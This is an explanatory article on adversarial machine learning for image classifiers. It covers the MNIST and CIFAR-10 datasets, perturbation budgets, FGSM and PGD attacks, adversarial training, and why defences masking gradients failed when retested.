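# Public benchmark datasets in adversarial machine learning: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and public fraud data

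## What does an attack on a public dataset test?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Most of its experiments concern classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph and "fraud" or "legitimate" for a card payment. The most studied attack changes the input and leaves the trained classifier alone. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early demonstration with a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when a computed pattern of grey speckle was laid over the digits, which a person could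 still read.

Two small public collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, became the usual testing ground for such experiments.

### The datasets

MNIST consists of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, taken from two sets released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training set, and 500 high-school students wrote the test set, which was substantially harder to recognise. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test data of the same kind, so they put half of the student writers in each new set and added employees' digits until each set had 60,000. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels and centred it in an image of 28×28, which makes 784 grey values per digit. Then they cut the test set to 10,000 digits, perhaps because the computers of 1994 were slow, as Yadav and Bottou (2019)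 suggest in *Cold Case*. The other 50,000 test digits were missing for some 25 years, until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from NIST's originals. They also found that 48 census employees wrote 4,999 of the official test digits, and that these neat digits add little to error rates.

CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, lists 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

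CIFAR-10's photographs are a relabelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, which its makers gathered from the web by searching for nouns. They withdrew the larger collection in 2020. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, they said that automated collection had let in derogatory categories and offensive pictures, and that the images were too many and too small to check by eye. CIFAR-10 stayed in circulation, and the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry cautions that images from the web may contain sensitive information.

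Unlike the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, public fraud data are tables. Each row is a payment or an application, and each column records a fact about it. Few rows are fraudulent, and these are the positives that a detector is meant to find.

### Budgets and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call for a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In most image experiments, the attacker succeeds with any wrong answer. Sometimes the attacker wants one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, someone who writes malware gains nothing from having a harmless program flagged as malicious.

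As for what the attacker can change, image research has settled on a limit of size. Write the input as a list of numbers x and the alteration as a list δ of the same length. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest δ that the attacker may use, and a norm is the rule for measuring how large δ is. Three norms recur:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, max |δᵢ|. With an L∞ budget of 0.1 the attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but none by more than 0.1.
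- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²). The attacker may spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.
- The L0 norm is the number of features changed, however far each one moves. Carlini and colleagues recommend it over L∞ for yes-or-no features, where a small change has no meaning.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the customary L∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Both appear in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which set the pattern for much later work. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight of those steps, or about 0.03. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. The usual justification is that an MNIST pixel in effect records "ink" or "no ink", and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier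 should therefore cope with changes well below 0.5. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7 shows only that the attack was weak.

Budgets under different norms cannot be converted into one another, so a classifier may do well under one and badly under another. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses both an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but the change has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

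The score that comes out of all this is robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier f gets right before any attack. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that it gets right under every allowed perturbation:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of test points (xᵢ, yᵢ) for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The allowed perturbations include no change at all, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The definition also relies on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Researchers choose ε small enough to make this plausible, but they don't check it for each image.

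### How an attack finds its perturbation

A robust model must classify every allowed image correctly. Within an L∞ budget, these images fill a box with 784 dimensions for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and no one can try them all. An attack searches that box for an image the model misclassifies.

Most methods rely on the gradient. During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the classifier is on an input x with true label y, and the gradient of L with respect to the model's parameters θ shows how to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. It shows, for each pixel, whether a little more brightness would make the classifier more wrong or less. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses this once:

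x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Discarding the sizes makes sense under an L∞ limit because the limit applies to each feature separately, so moving one feature by the full ε doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

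A classifier with only two features shows the whole procedure. Let it compute the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and answer "positive" when s is above zero. Take the point (0.6, 0.4), whose true class is positive. Its score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier is right. To raise the loss the attacker must lower the score, which means lowering x₁ (its weight is positive) and raising x₂ (its weight is negative). The sign vector is therefore (−1, +1). With an L∞ budget of 0.15, FGSM produces (0.45, 0.55), whose score is 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the answer flips. With a budget of 0.05 it produces (0.55, 0.45), the score is still 0.15, and the attack fails.

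The score falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 3ε. So the break-even budget for this point is 0.3/3 = 0.1, and no smaller budget can succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues built their account of adversarial examples on this sum. If a linear classifier has n features and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε whatever n is. The attacker can therefore shift the score much further with the 784 features of an MNIST image or the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image than with two, because many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen to them too.

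For a linear classifier FGSM is exact: no other perturbation within the L∞ budget does more damage. For a neural network it is a guess, because the gradient changes direction as the input moves, and one long step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes FGSM as designed for speed and not for the best result. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes more care. The version in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) goes like this:

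1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there and take a small step of size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: move any feature that has left the budget, or the valid pixel range, back to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

A thorough attacker then restarts from other random points and counts the input as broken if any run succeeds. In the two-feature example, with ε = 0.15 and α = 0.1, suppose the random start is (0.62, 0.35), where the score is 0.39. The first step moves to (0.52, 0.45) and lowers the score to 0.09. The second moves to (0.42, 0.55), but x₁ is then 0.18 from its original value, which exceeds ε, so projection returns it to 0.45. The result, (0.45, 0.55), is the same point FGSM reached in one step, since additional steps help only when the classifier is not linear.

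### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that some allowed perturbation of a test input fools the classifier, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists, because a better search might have found one. Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried, and the true share is the same or lower.

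Five positive test points for the classifier above show the gap. Both attacks have a budget of 0.15. The third column gives the scores after a lazy attack that changes only x₂, and the last column gives the scores after FGSM.

| Test point | Score before attack | Only x₂ altered | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
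| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| Share correct | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The classifier's true robust accuracy is 40%, but someone who tried only the lazy attack would report 80%, equal to clean accuracy, and might conclude that the classifier was immune. The true figure can be computed here because the classifier is linear. For neural networks, Croce and colleagues note, the exact computation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in general), even with a single layer. Some methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained with the proof in mind.

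Measured accuracy also depends on the attack at full scale. Mądry and colleagues attacked one defended MNIST network repeatedly at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network, attacked at 8/255, fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20. Within each series, only the attacker's effort differs. The choice of attack moved the CIFAR-10 figure by about ten percentage points, which is large compared with ordinary sampling error. By the standard formula that Yadav and Bottou use, the sampling error for a share near 46% on 10,000 test images is about one point either way.

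Mądry and colleagues thought that PGD's search for adversarial examples stopped at more or less the right place. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence about those images and networks, but it does not cover attacks that work without gradients or defences that make the gradients useless. RobustBench therefore scores every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. RobustBench was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

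### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so they need the model's parameters. Attacks with this full access are called white-box attacks. A black-box attack has access only to the model's outputs, or no access at all. Carlini and colleagues distinguish black-box attacks by how many queries the attacker can make, whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the chosen class, and whether the attacker has the training data.

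In a transfer attack, an attacker with no access to the target model builds adversarial examples on their own model, the surrogate, and uses them against the target. This works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, though how well it works depends heavily on the surrogate. 7-step PGD with full access to the defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack left accuracy at 64.2% when built on a separately trained copy of the defended network, and at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when built on a copy that had only ordinary training.

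Anyone who had run only that last attack would have thought the network almost invulnerable. This is the main reason evaluations assume a white-box attacker, even where no real attacker would have such access. Carlini and colleagues also cite the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on its design staying secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. The inference from white-box to black-box robustness is reliable only if the white-box attacks tested are strong.

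### Adversarial training

The defence that goes with these attacks is adversarial training: train the model on adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average, over training data (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch of training images, a program runs PGD on every image against the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It has to make new adversarial examples each time because the old ones were computed against earlier parameters.

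In one round of training the two-feature classifier, the attack moves the training point (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), where the score is −0.15. The usual logistic formula converts this score to a probability of 0.537 for the wrong answer. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 then adds 0.5 × 0.537 times the altered features to the weights, and 0.5 × 0.537 to the constant. The new score is roughly 2.12x₁ − 0.85x₂ − 0.23. It is 0.70 at the original point and 0.25 at the worst point within the budget, so the attack that succeeded before the update now fails. Training points of the negative class push the boundary the other way, and the finished classifier is a compromise between the two effects.

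Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples from MNIST at a budget of 0.25, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference (error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), because random changes mostly cancel out in the score, while the attacker's changes all push it in the same direction.

But 17.9% is an error rate against FGSM, the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples learns to handle that narrow set of inputs but shows no robustness to PGD. They trained with PGD instead, using 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They also found that the network had to be large. A small network that could learn MNIST well by ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training.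 The method also takes more compute, since seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every parameter update.

### Right on its dataset, and right elsewhere

A result such as "45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255" can mislead in two unrelated ways. The number may be too high because the attack was too weak, which researchers can discover by using more computing or a better-designed attack on the same dataset. Or the number may be correct for CIFAR-10 but not carry over to other data or a deployed system, which further attacks on CIFAR-10 cannot reveal.

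Clean accuracy offers a mild example of the second kind of failure. Yadav and Bottou trained a standard small network on MNIST and measured an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 1.08% on the 50,000 recovered ones, which come from the same NIST collection. The ranking of classifiers was more stable than their error rates. Since an error rate can differ by a quarter of a percentage point between two portions of one collection, whether a benchmark figure holds in a bank or a car has to be measured.

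Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks are a poor match for real threats, but still defend their use. They argue that robustness to small L∞ or L2 changes does not imply robustness to a realistic attacker, but that a model vulnerable to such changes will almost certainly be vulnerable to a realistic attacker too. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second is plausible for images that an attacker can edit directly, but becomes less so as the attacker's control over the input decreases. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker can set each of an image's 3,072 numbers at will, while someone who has to hold a printed sign up to a camera, or get a payment through a bank's own forms, cannot set the model's input so freely.

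## Why did MNIST and CIFAR-10 become standard?

The people who built MNIST and CIFAR-10 wanted to compare ordinary image classifiers. Research on attacks began with spam. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got past linear spam filters by altering the text of emails. Biggio and colleagues later turned to digits, using gradients to attack a linear classifier, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) and a neural network. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in a different survey whose main title is also *Adversarial Examples*, credit them with the first such attack on MNIST, and add that a person could easily tell the altered digits apart.

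The alterations became hard to see with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues. They attacked small MNIST networks and two much larger ones: QuocNet, which was trained on YouTube images, and AlexNet, which classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. Their attack looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, without a fixed limit on its size, and they reported the average size of those changes.

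Early work on defences used the same set-up, usually with the small networks. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Gu and Rigazio, includes an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, or about 90,000 adjustable parameters. It misclassified 1.77% of clean test digits and 99.9% of those altered by the attack. Their defence penalised the network during training for reacting to small changes in its input. The attack still worked but needed larger changes, which counted as progress.

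Goodfellow and colleagues set a fixed limit on the change to an image instead of searching for the smallest change that fooled the network. The limit was 0.25 on MNIST, 0.1 on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, and a single brightness step on an ImageNet photograph. MNIST also gave them a long record of published error rates for comparison. Adversarial training lowered their network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782%, against a previous best of 0.79% for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged. That lead is less than one digit in a test set of 10,000, and they called the two results statistically indistinguishable, but so fine a comparison is possible only on a dataset that researchers have shared for years.

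In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, tested them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and showed that a leading defence of the time offered little protection. Mądry and colleagues then set the limits on perturbation size that became customary. They also published their code and invited anyone to attack their two defended networks, so everyone who attacked a given network worked with the same images and the same limit.

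### Attacks went to ImageNet, defences stayed small

Yuan and colleagues tabulate the datasets used in 18 papers on attacks. ImageNet appears in 14 of the papers, MNIST in 10 and CIFAR-10 in 4. The table leaves out a CIFAR-10 test by Goodfellow and colleagues, which would raise the CIFAR-10 count to 5. Twelve of the 18 papers include attacks on GoogLeNet, a well-known ImageNet network. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) also lists these three datasets as the most frequently used.

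This seems to conflict with Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, which says early work relied mostly on MNIST and CIFAR. The difference is probably between attacks and defences. An attacker can download a trained ImageNet network and try a few hundred pictures, whereas someone who proposes a new way of training has to train the network. Yuan and colleagues note that most attack papers use only part of ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack that Rony and colleagues tested on all three datasets, but when they used it for adversarial training, they reported results on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

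### What small images save

Adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step adds one gradient computation to the one that ordinary training needs. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so training took about 8 and 41 times as long. For a small network that ordinarily trains in an hour, that means about 8 or 41 hours, which a university group can manage. If ordinary training takes a week, 7-step training takes about two months.

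Larger images and larger datasets multiply this computation. The table compares MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, whose images researchers commonly crop to 224×224 pixels.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Gradient computations in one pass through the training images, 7-step attack | 480,000 | 400,000 | about 10.2 million |
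| Queries to estimate one gradient, one number at a time | 1,568 | 6,144 | 301,056 |

ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has 49 times as many pixels. If the work per pixel stays the same, one pass of adversarial training takes over 1,200 times as much computation. The estimate is crude, because networks for large images shrink them early, but it helps explain why a group with one or two graphics processors would stay with CIFAR-10.

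Black-box attackers (the last row of the table) can estimate a gradient by nudging each input number up and down and watching the output. Early methods needed far more queries than later ones, so they were much easier to try on small images. Some white-box attacks also needed a lot of computation. The method of Szegedy and colleagues was so slow that, according to Serban and colleagues, adversarial training with it was almost impossible on a large dataset. A 2015 attack by Papernot and colleagues succeeded 97% of the time by changing about 4% of an image's features (some 32 pixels of an MNIST digit), but working out which pixels to change took a lot of computation on big images. MNIST is the only dataset listed for this attack in the table by Yuan and colleagues.

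Careful testing also takes a lot of computation. The strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Running it on 10,000 test digits takes up to 20 million gradient computations, about as many as eight passes through the training set with their 40-step method.

Proofs of robustness are even harder to scale. Many networks consist of units that either pass on their input (on) or output zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and a standard method finds the worst perturbation exactly. But the MNIST network of Gu and Rigazio has 200 hidden units, and so up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A verification program can discard nearly all of them, because most units cannot switch under a small perturbation. With 20 units that could still switch, about a million patterns remain, and with 40, about a trillion. Efficient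 search avoids checking many of these individually, but larger networks and larger images leave more units that could switch, so exact verification has been practical mainly for small networks on small inputs.

Once a few groups had published results with the same dataset and attack settings, other researchers had a reason to use them too. Yuan and colleagues complain that attack papers are hard to compare when they use different datasets and target models. Even on a single dataset, an error rate under FGSM at 0.25 can't be compared with one under PGD at 0.3. Researchers who use CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 can copy the results of competing defenses from their papers or download the trained networks from RobustBench. With another dataset, they would have to retrain those defenses themselves, and adversarially training ten of them with 7 attack steps each takes as much compute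 as 80 ordinary training runs.

### Does a failure tell more than a success?

Convenience explains why researchers use small datasets, but it does not justify the conclusions they draw from them. The best justification is that small datasets are good at exposing bad ideas. A defence that cannot protect a classifier of ten digits is unlikely to protect one that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Yuan and colleagues describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 as easy to attack and defend because they are simple and small. Success on them is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works.

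To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose researchers propose 1,000 defences, of which 100 would work on large images. Suppose also that 95 of those 100 pass a test on small images, as do 450 of the other 900.

- Of the 455 that fail, 5 would have worked. A failure cuts a defence's chances from 10% to about 1%.
- Of the 545 that pass, 95 would work. A pass raises the chances from 10% to about 17%.

The argument holds only if a sound defence almost never fails on small images. If only 50 of the 100 sound defences passed, a failure would leave the chance that a defence is sound at 10%, where it started.

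The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to accept the assumption. In this account, small changes add up over the features, so an attack can have a larger total effect on a larger image. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture by one brightness step (1/255) adds up to 590, while changing every MNIST pixel by the full 0.3 budget adds up to 235. If the weights are of equal size, the larger image is easier to attack even under a far tighter limit, but the weights need not be of equal size. Tanay and Griffin, whose objection Serban and colleagues summarise, point out that the ordinary signal in a network also grows with the number of features, so the ratio between signal and attack can stay the same. On their view, image size alone does not support the assumption, and the case for it has to rest on the difficulty of the task.

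A good method can fail on small data for several reasons. The network may be too small, as Mądry and colleagues found with PGD training on MNIST. Anyone who had tried only a small network would have rejected one of the few defences that have lasted. There may also be too little data. Serban and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues that learning to be robust can require many more examples than learning to be accurate. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so a method might fail there but work with millions of images. Some defences also rely on properties of natural photographs that a 28×28 digit doesn't have, so MNIST cannot test them fairly.

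Of these, only the small network is an observed reversal, and it happened within MNIST. The argument still holds, but its conclusion is narrower. A failure on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is strong evidence against the particular network, amount of data and budget that a researcher tried, and weaker evidence against the idea behind the defence. The evidence is strongest when someone has found an adversarial example, since the defence was supposed to rule out such examples.

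### When researchers tune to the benchmark

The asymmetry also explains why heavy reuse of a dataset is harmful. After one bad result, researchers usually adjust their idea and try again. Suppose that in the invented example each team may try three variants, and that each variant of an unsound defence has an independent 50% chance of passing. Then about 788 of the 900 unsound defences (87.5%) pass at least once, as do practically all of the sound ones. A published pass now raises the chance that a defence is sound from 10% to only about 11%. Failures would still be informative, but they tend to go unpublished.

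For clean accuracy, reusing the test set has done little damage. The digits Yadav and Bottou recovered were, in effect, a fresh MNIST test set that nobody had been able to tune to. Error rates were only slightly higher on these digits, and classifiers kept roughly the same ranking. This is good evidence that choosing models on the same 10,000 digits for decades has not made the choices worthless.

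This is less reassuring for robustness research, which reuses the attack and the perturbation budget as well as the images. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) gives an early example from MNIST. A network trained on adversarial examples from an existing attack algorithm learned to resist that algorithm's examples but not those from a new one. A network trained on the new algorithm's examples resisted both. The paper attributes this to the first network overfitting to the attack it was trained on. Testing with a second attack revealed the overfitting, which new digits alone would not have done.

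Larger images do not fix this kind of overfitting. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a finding by Kurakin and colleagues that some networks trained on single-step attacks such as FGSM were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An attack should never improve accuracy, so these scores were not measuring resistance. The networks had learned to recognise the simple pattern that the attack leaves behind. A benchmark therefore needs new attacks at least as much as it needs new images. The repeated failure of published defences under new attacks supports this.

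### What the small datasets are still used for

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both remain in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) works with MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in the same 28×28 format as MNIST's digits. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses MNIST alongside ImageNet for speed. This is sensible, because a researcher can look for an effect on MNIST, where experiments are quick, before checking it on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also remains the common benchmark for defended networks through RobustBench.

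Research on attacks has largely moved to ImageNet, which Yuan and colleagues had already called the best dataset for evaluating attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the move to ImageNet's higher resolution and larger number of classes, and to evidence that methods developed on MNIST or CIFAR did not always generalize. ImageNet also allows experiments that are impossible on MNIST, such as testing attacks that alter only the colour channels.

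An attacker who needs only some wrong answer has an easier time on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in one respect, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar to one another. Ozbulak and colleagues took 19,025 pictures that seven networks all classified correctly, and made 289,244 adversarial examples that each fooled at least one network other than the one used to build it. In 71% of cases the wrong answer was among the five classes that the network had ranked highest for the original picture. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, which fill 130 of the classes, about 85% were classified as another member of the same group. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. CIFAR-10 also has a few similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, but with only ten classes, most errors confuse things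 that are clearly different.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, so researchers cannot use them to test models that process text. One of the 18 attack papers in the table by Yuan and colleagues already used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Researchers who attack today's language models work with written prompts, so limits on pixel changes do not apply.

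## Why did so many reported defences fail when retested?

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues insist that a retest counts as a break only if the attacker keeps to the threat model that the defence's creators stated. The retests described here therefore used the same datasets and budgets as the original papers. They found adversarial examples within those budgets that the original attacks had missed, so harder data had little to do with the failures.

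### How a defence can hide its gradients

A common reason is gradient masking, a defect that hides useful gradients from an attack. If the gradient is zero or random, or points the wrong way, PGD's search stalls, and the researcher records the failed attack as a success for the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of masking and how to attack each.

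Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which have no usable slope. If a defence rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the two-feature classifier from earlier computes its score of 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, the point (0.6, 0.4) still scores 0.3. Rounding removes any tiny change to either feature, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the point.

The answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step g had returned its input unchanged:

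∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

In the example, this restores the gradient of the undefended classifier. With a budget of 0.15, the attack moves the point to (0.45, 0.55), the defence rounds it to (0.4, 0.6), and the score drops to −0.3. The smallest budget that works on this point is about 0.1 with or without rounding, so the rounding stopped FGSM but added no robustness.

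Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, turns each colour value into a row of yes-or-no flags, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), was 50%, or 80% when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone left about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

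Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. If the two-feature classifier ignored one feature at random on every run, the gradient from any single run would cover only the other. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many runs and uses the average to alter the input. One such defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet images. The strongest attack its creators tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced accuracy to 0%.

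Exploding or vanishing gradients occur when a defence passes an image through many rounds of computation. The gradient is then a product with one factor per round, so if each of fifty rounds halves it, less than one part in 10¹⁵ remains. An attacker can avoid the long computation through reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

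Defense-GAN replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the network's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, but the real one was imprecise and altered them, which made it harder to attack. They then tried BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of digits.

### Nine defences from one conference

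These cases come from Athalye and colleagues' survey of ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table gives the accuracy left after their attacks on each defence alone. They scaled the L2 budgets by the number of pixels.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
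| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | L2 0.005 | Shattered | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Vanishing | 9% |
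| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 0.005 | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | None found | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues report completely circumventing six of those and partly circumventing Defense-GAN. One of the six, local intrinsic dimensionality, is a measure for detecting adversarial examples, and its creators had not offered it as a defence. The two methods that withstood retesting both use adversarial training, although the creators of the cascade version had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

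Defences failed on all three image datasets, including ImageNet, so testing on larger images would not have exposed the weaknesses. Some of the original tests were too weak. For example, stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random, had originally been tested with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, defeated it.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

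Several of these defences had shown warning signs. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had cut thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, while its creators' white-box attack had cut it only to 80%. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it. Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a checklist in their 2019 guide, and the main checks are listed below with the reasons for them.

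- An unlimited budget must bring accuracy to zero. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails is faulty. Even a large finite budget should reduce accuracy to random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10), because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.
- A larger budget must not lower the attack's success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.
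- Many small steps must beat one big step. If FGSM finds more adversarial examples than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
- White-box attacks must beat attacks without gradients, transfer attacks and random noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. Random noise can't replace an attack, though, since a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-billion failure.
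- Doubling the number of steps should change nothing. If accuracy falls further, the attack had not finished.
- The attack must work on a similar network without the defence. Otherwise the fault may lie in the attack's code.
- The paper must report clean accuracy. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs must also show how many harmless ones it turns away.
- The researchers should release their code and trained networks. Rebuilding the 2018 defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as attacking them.

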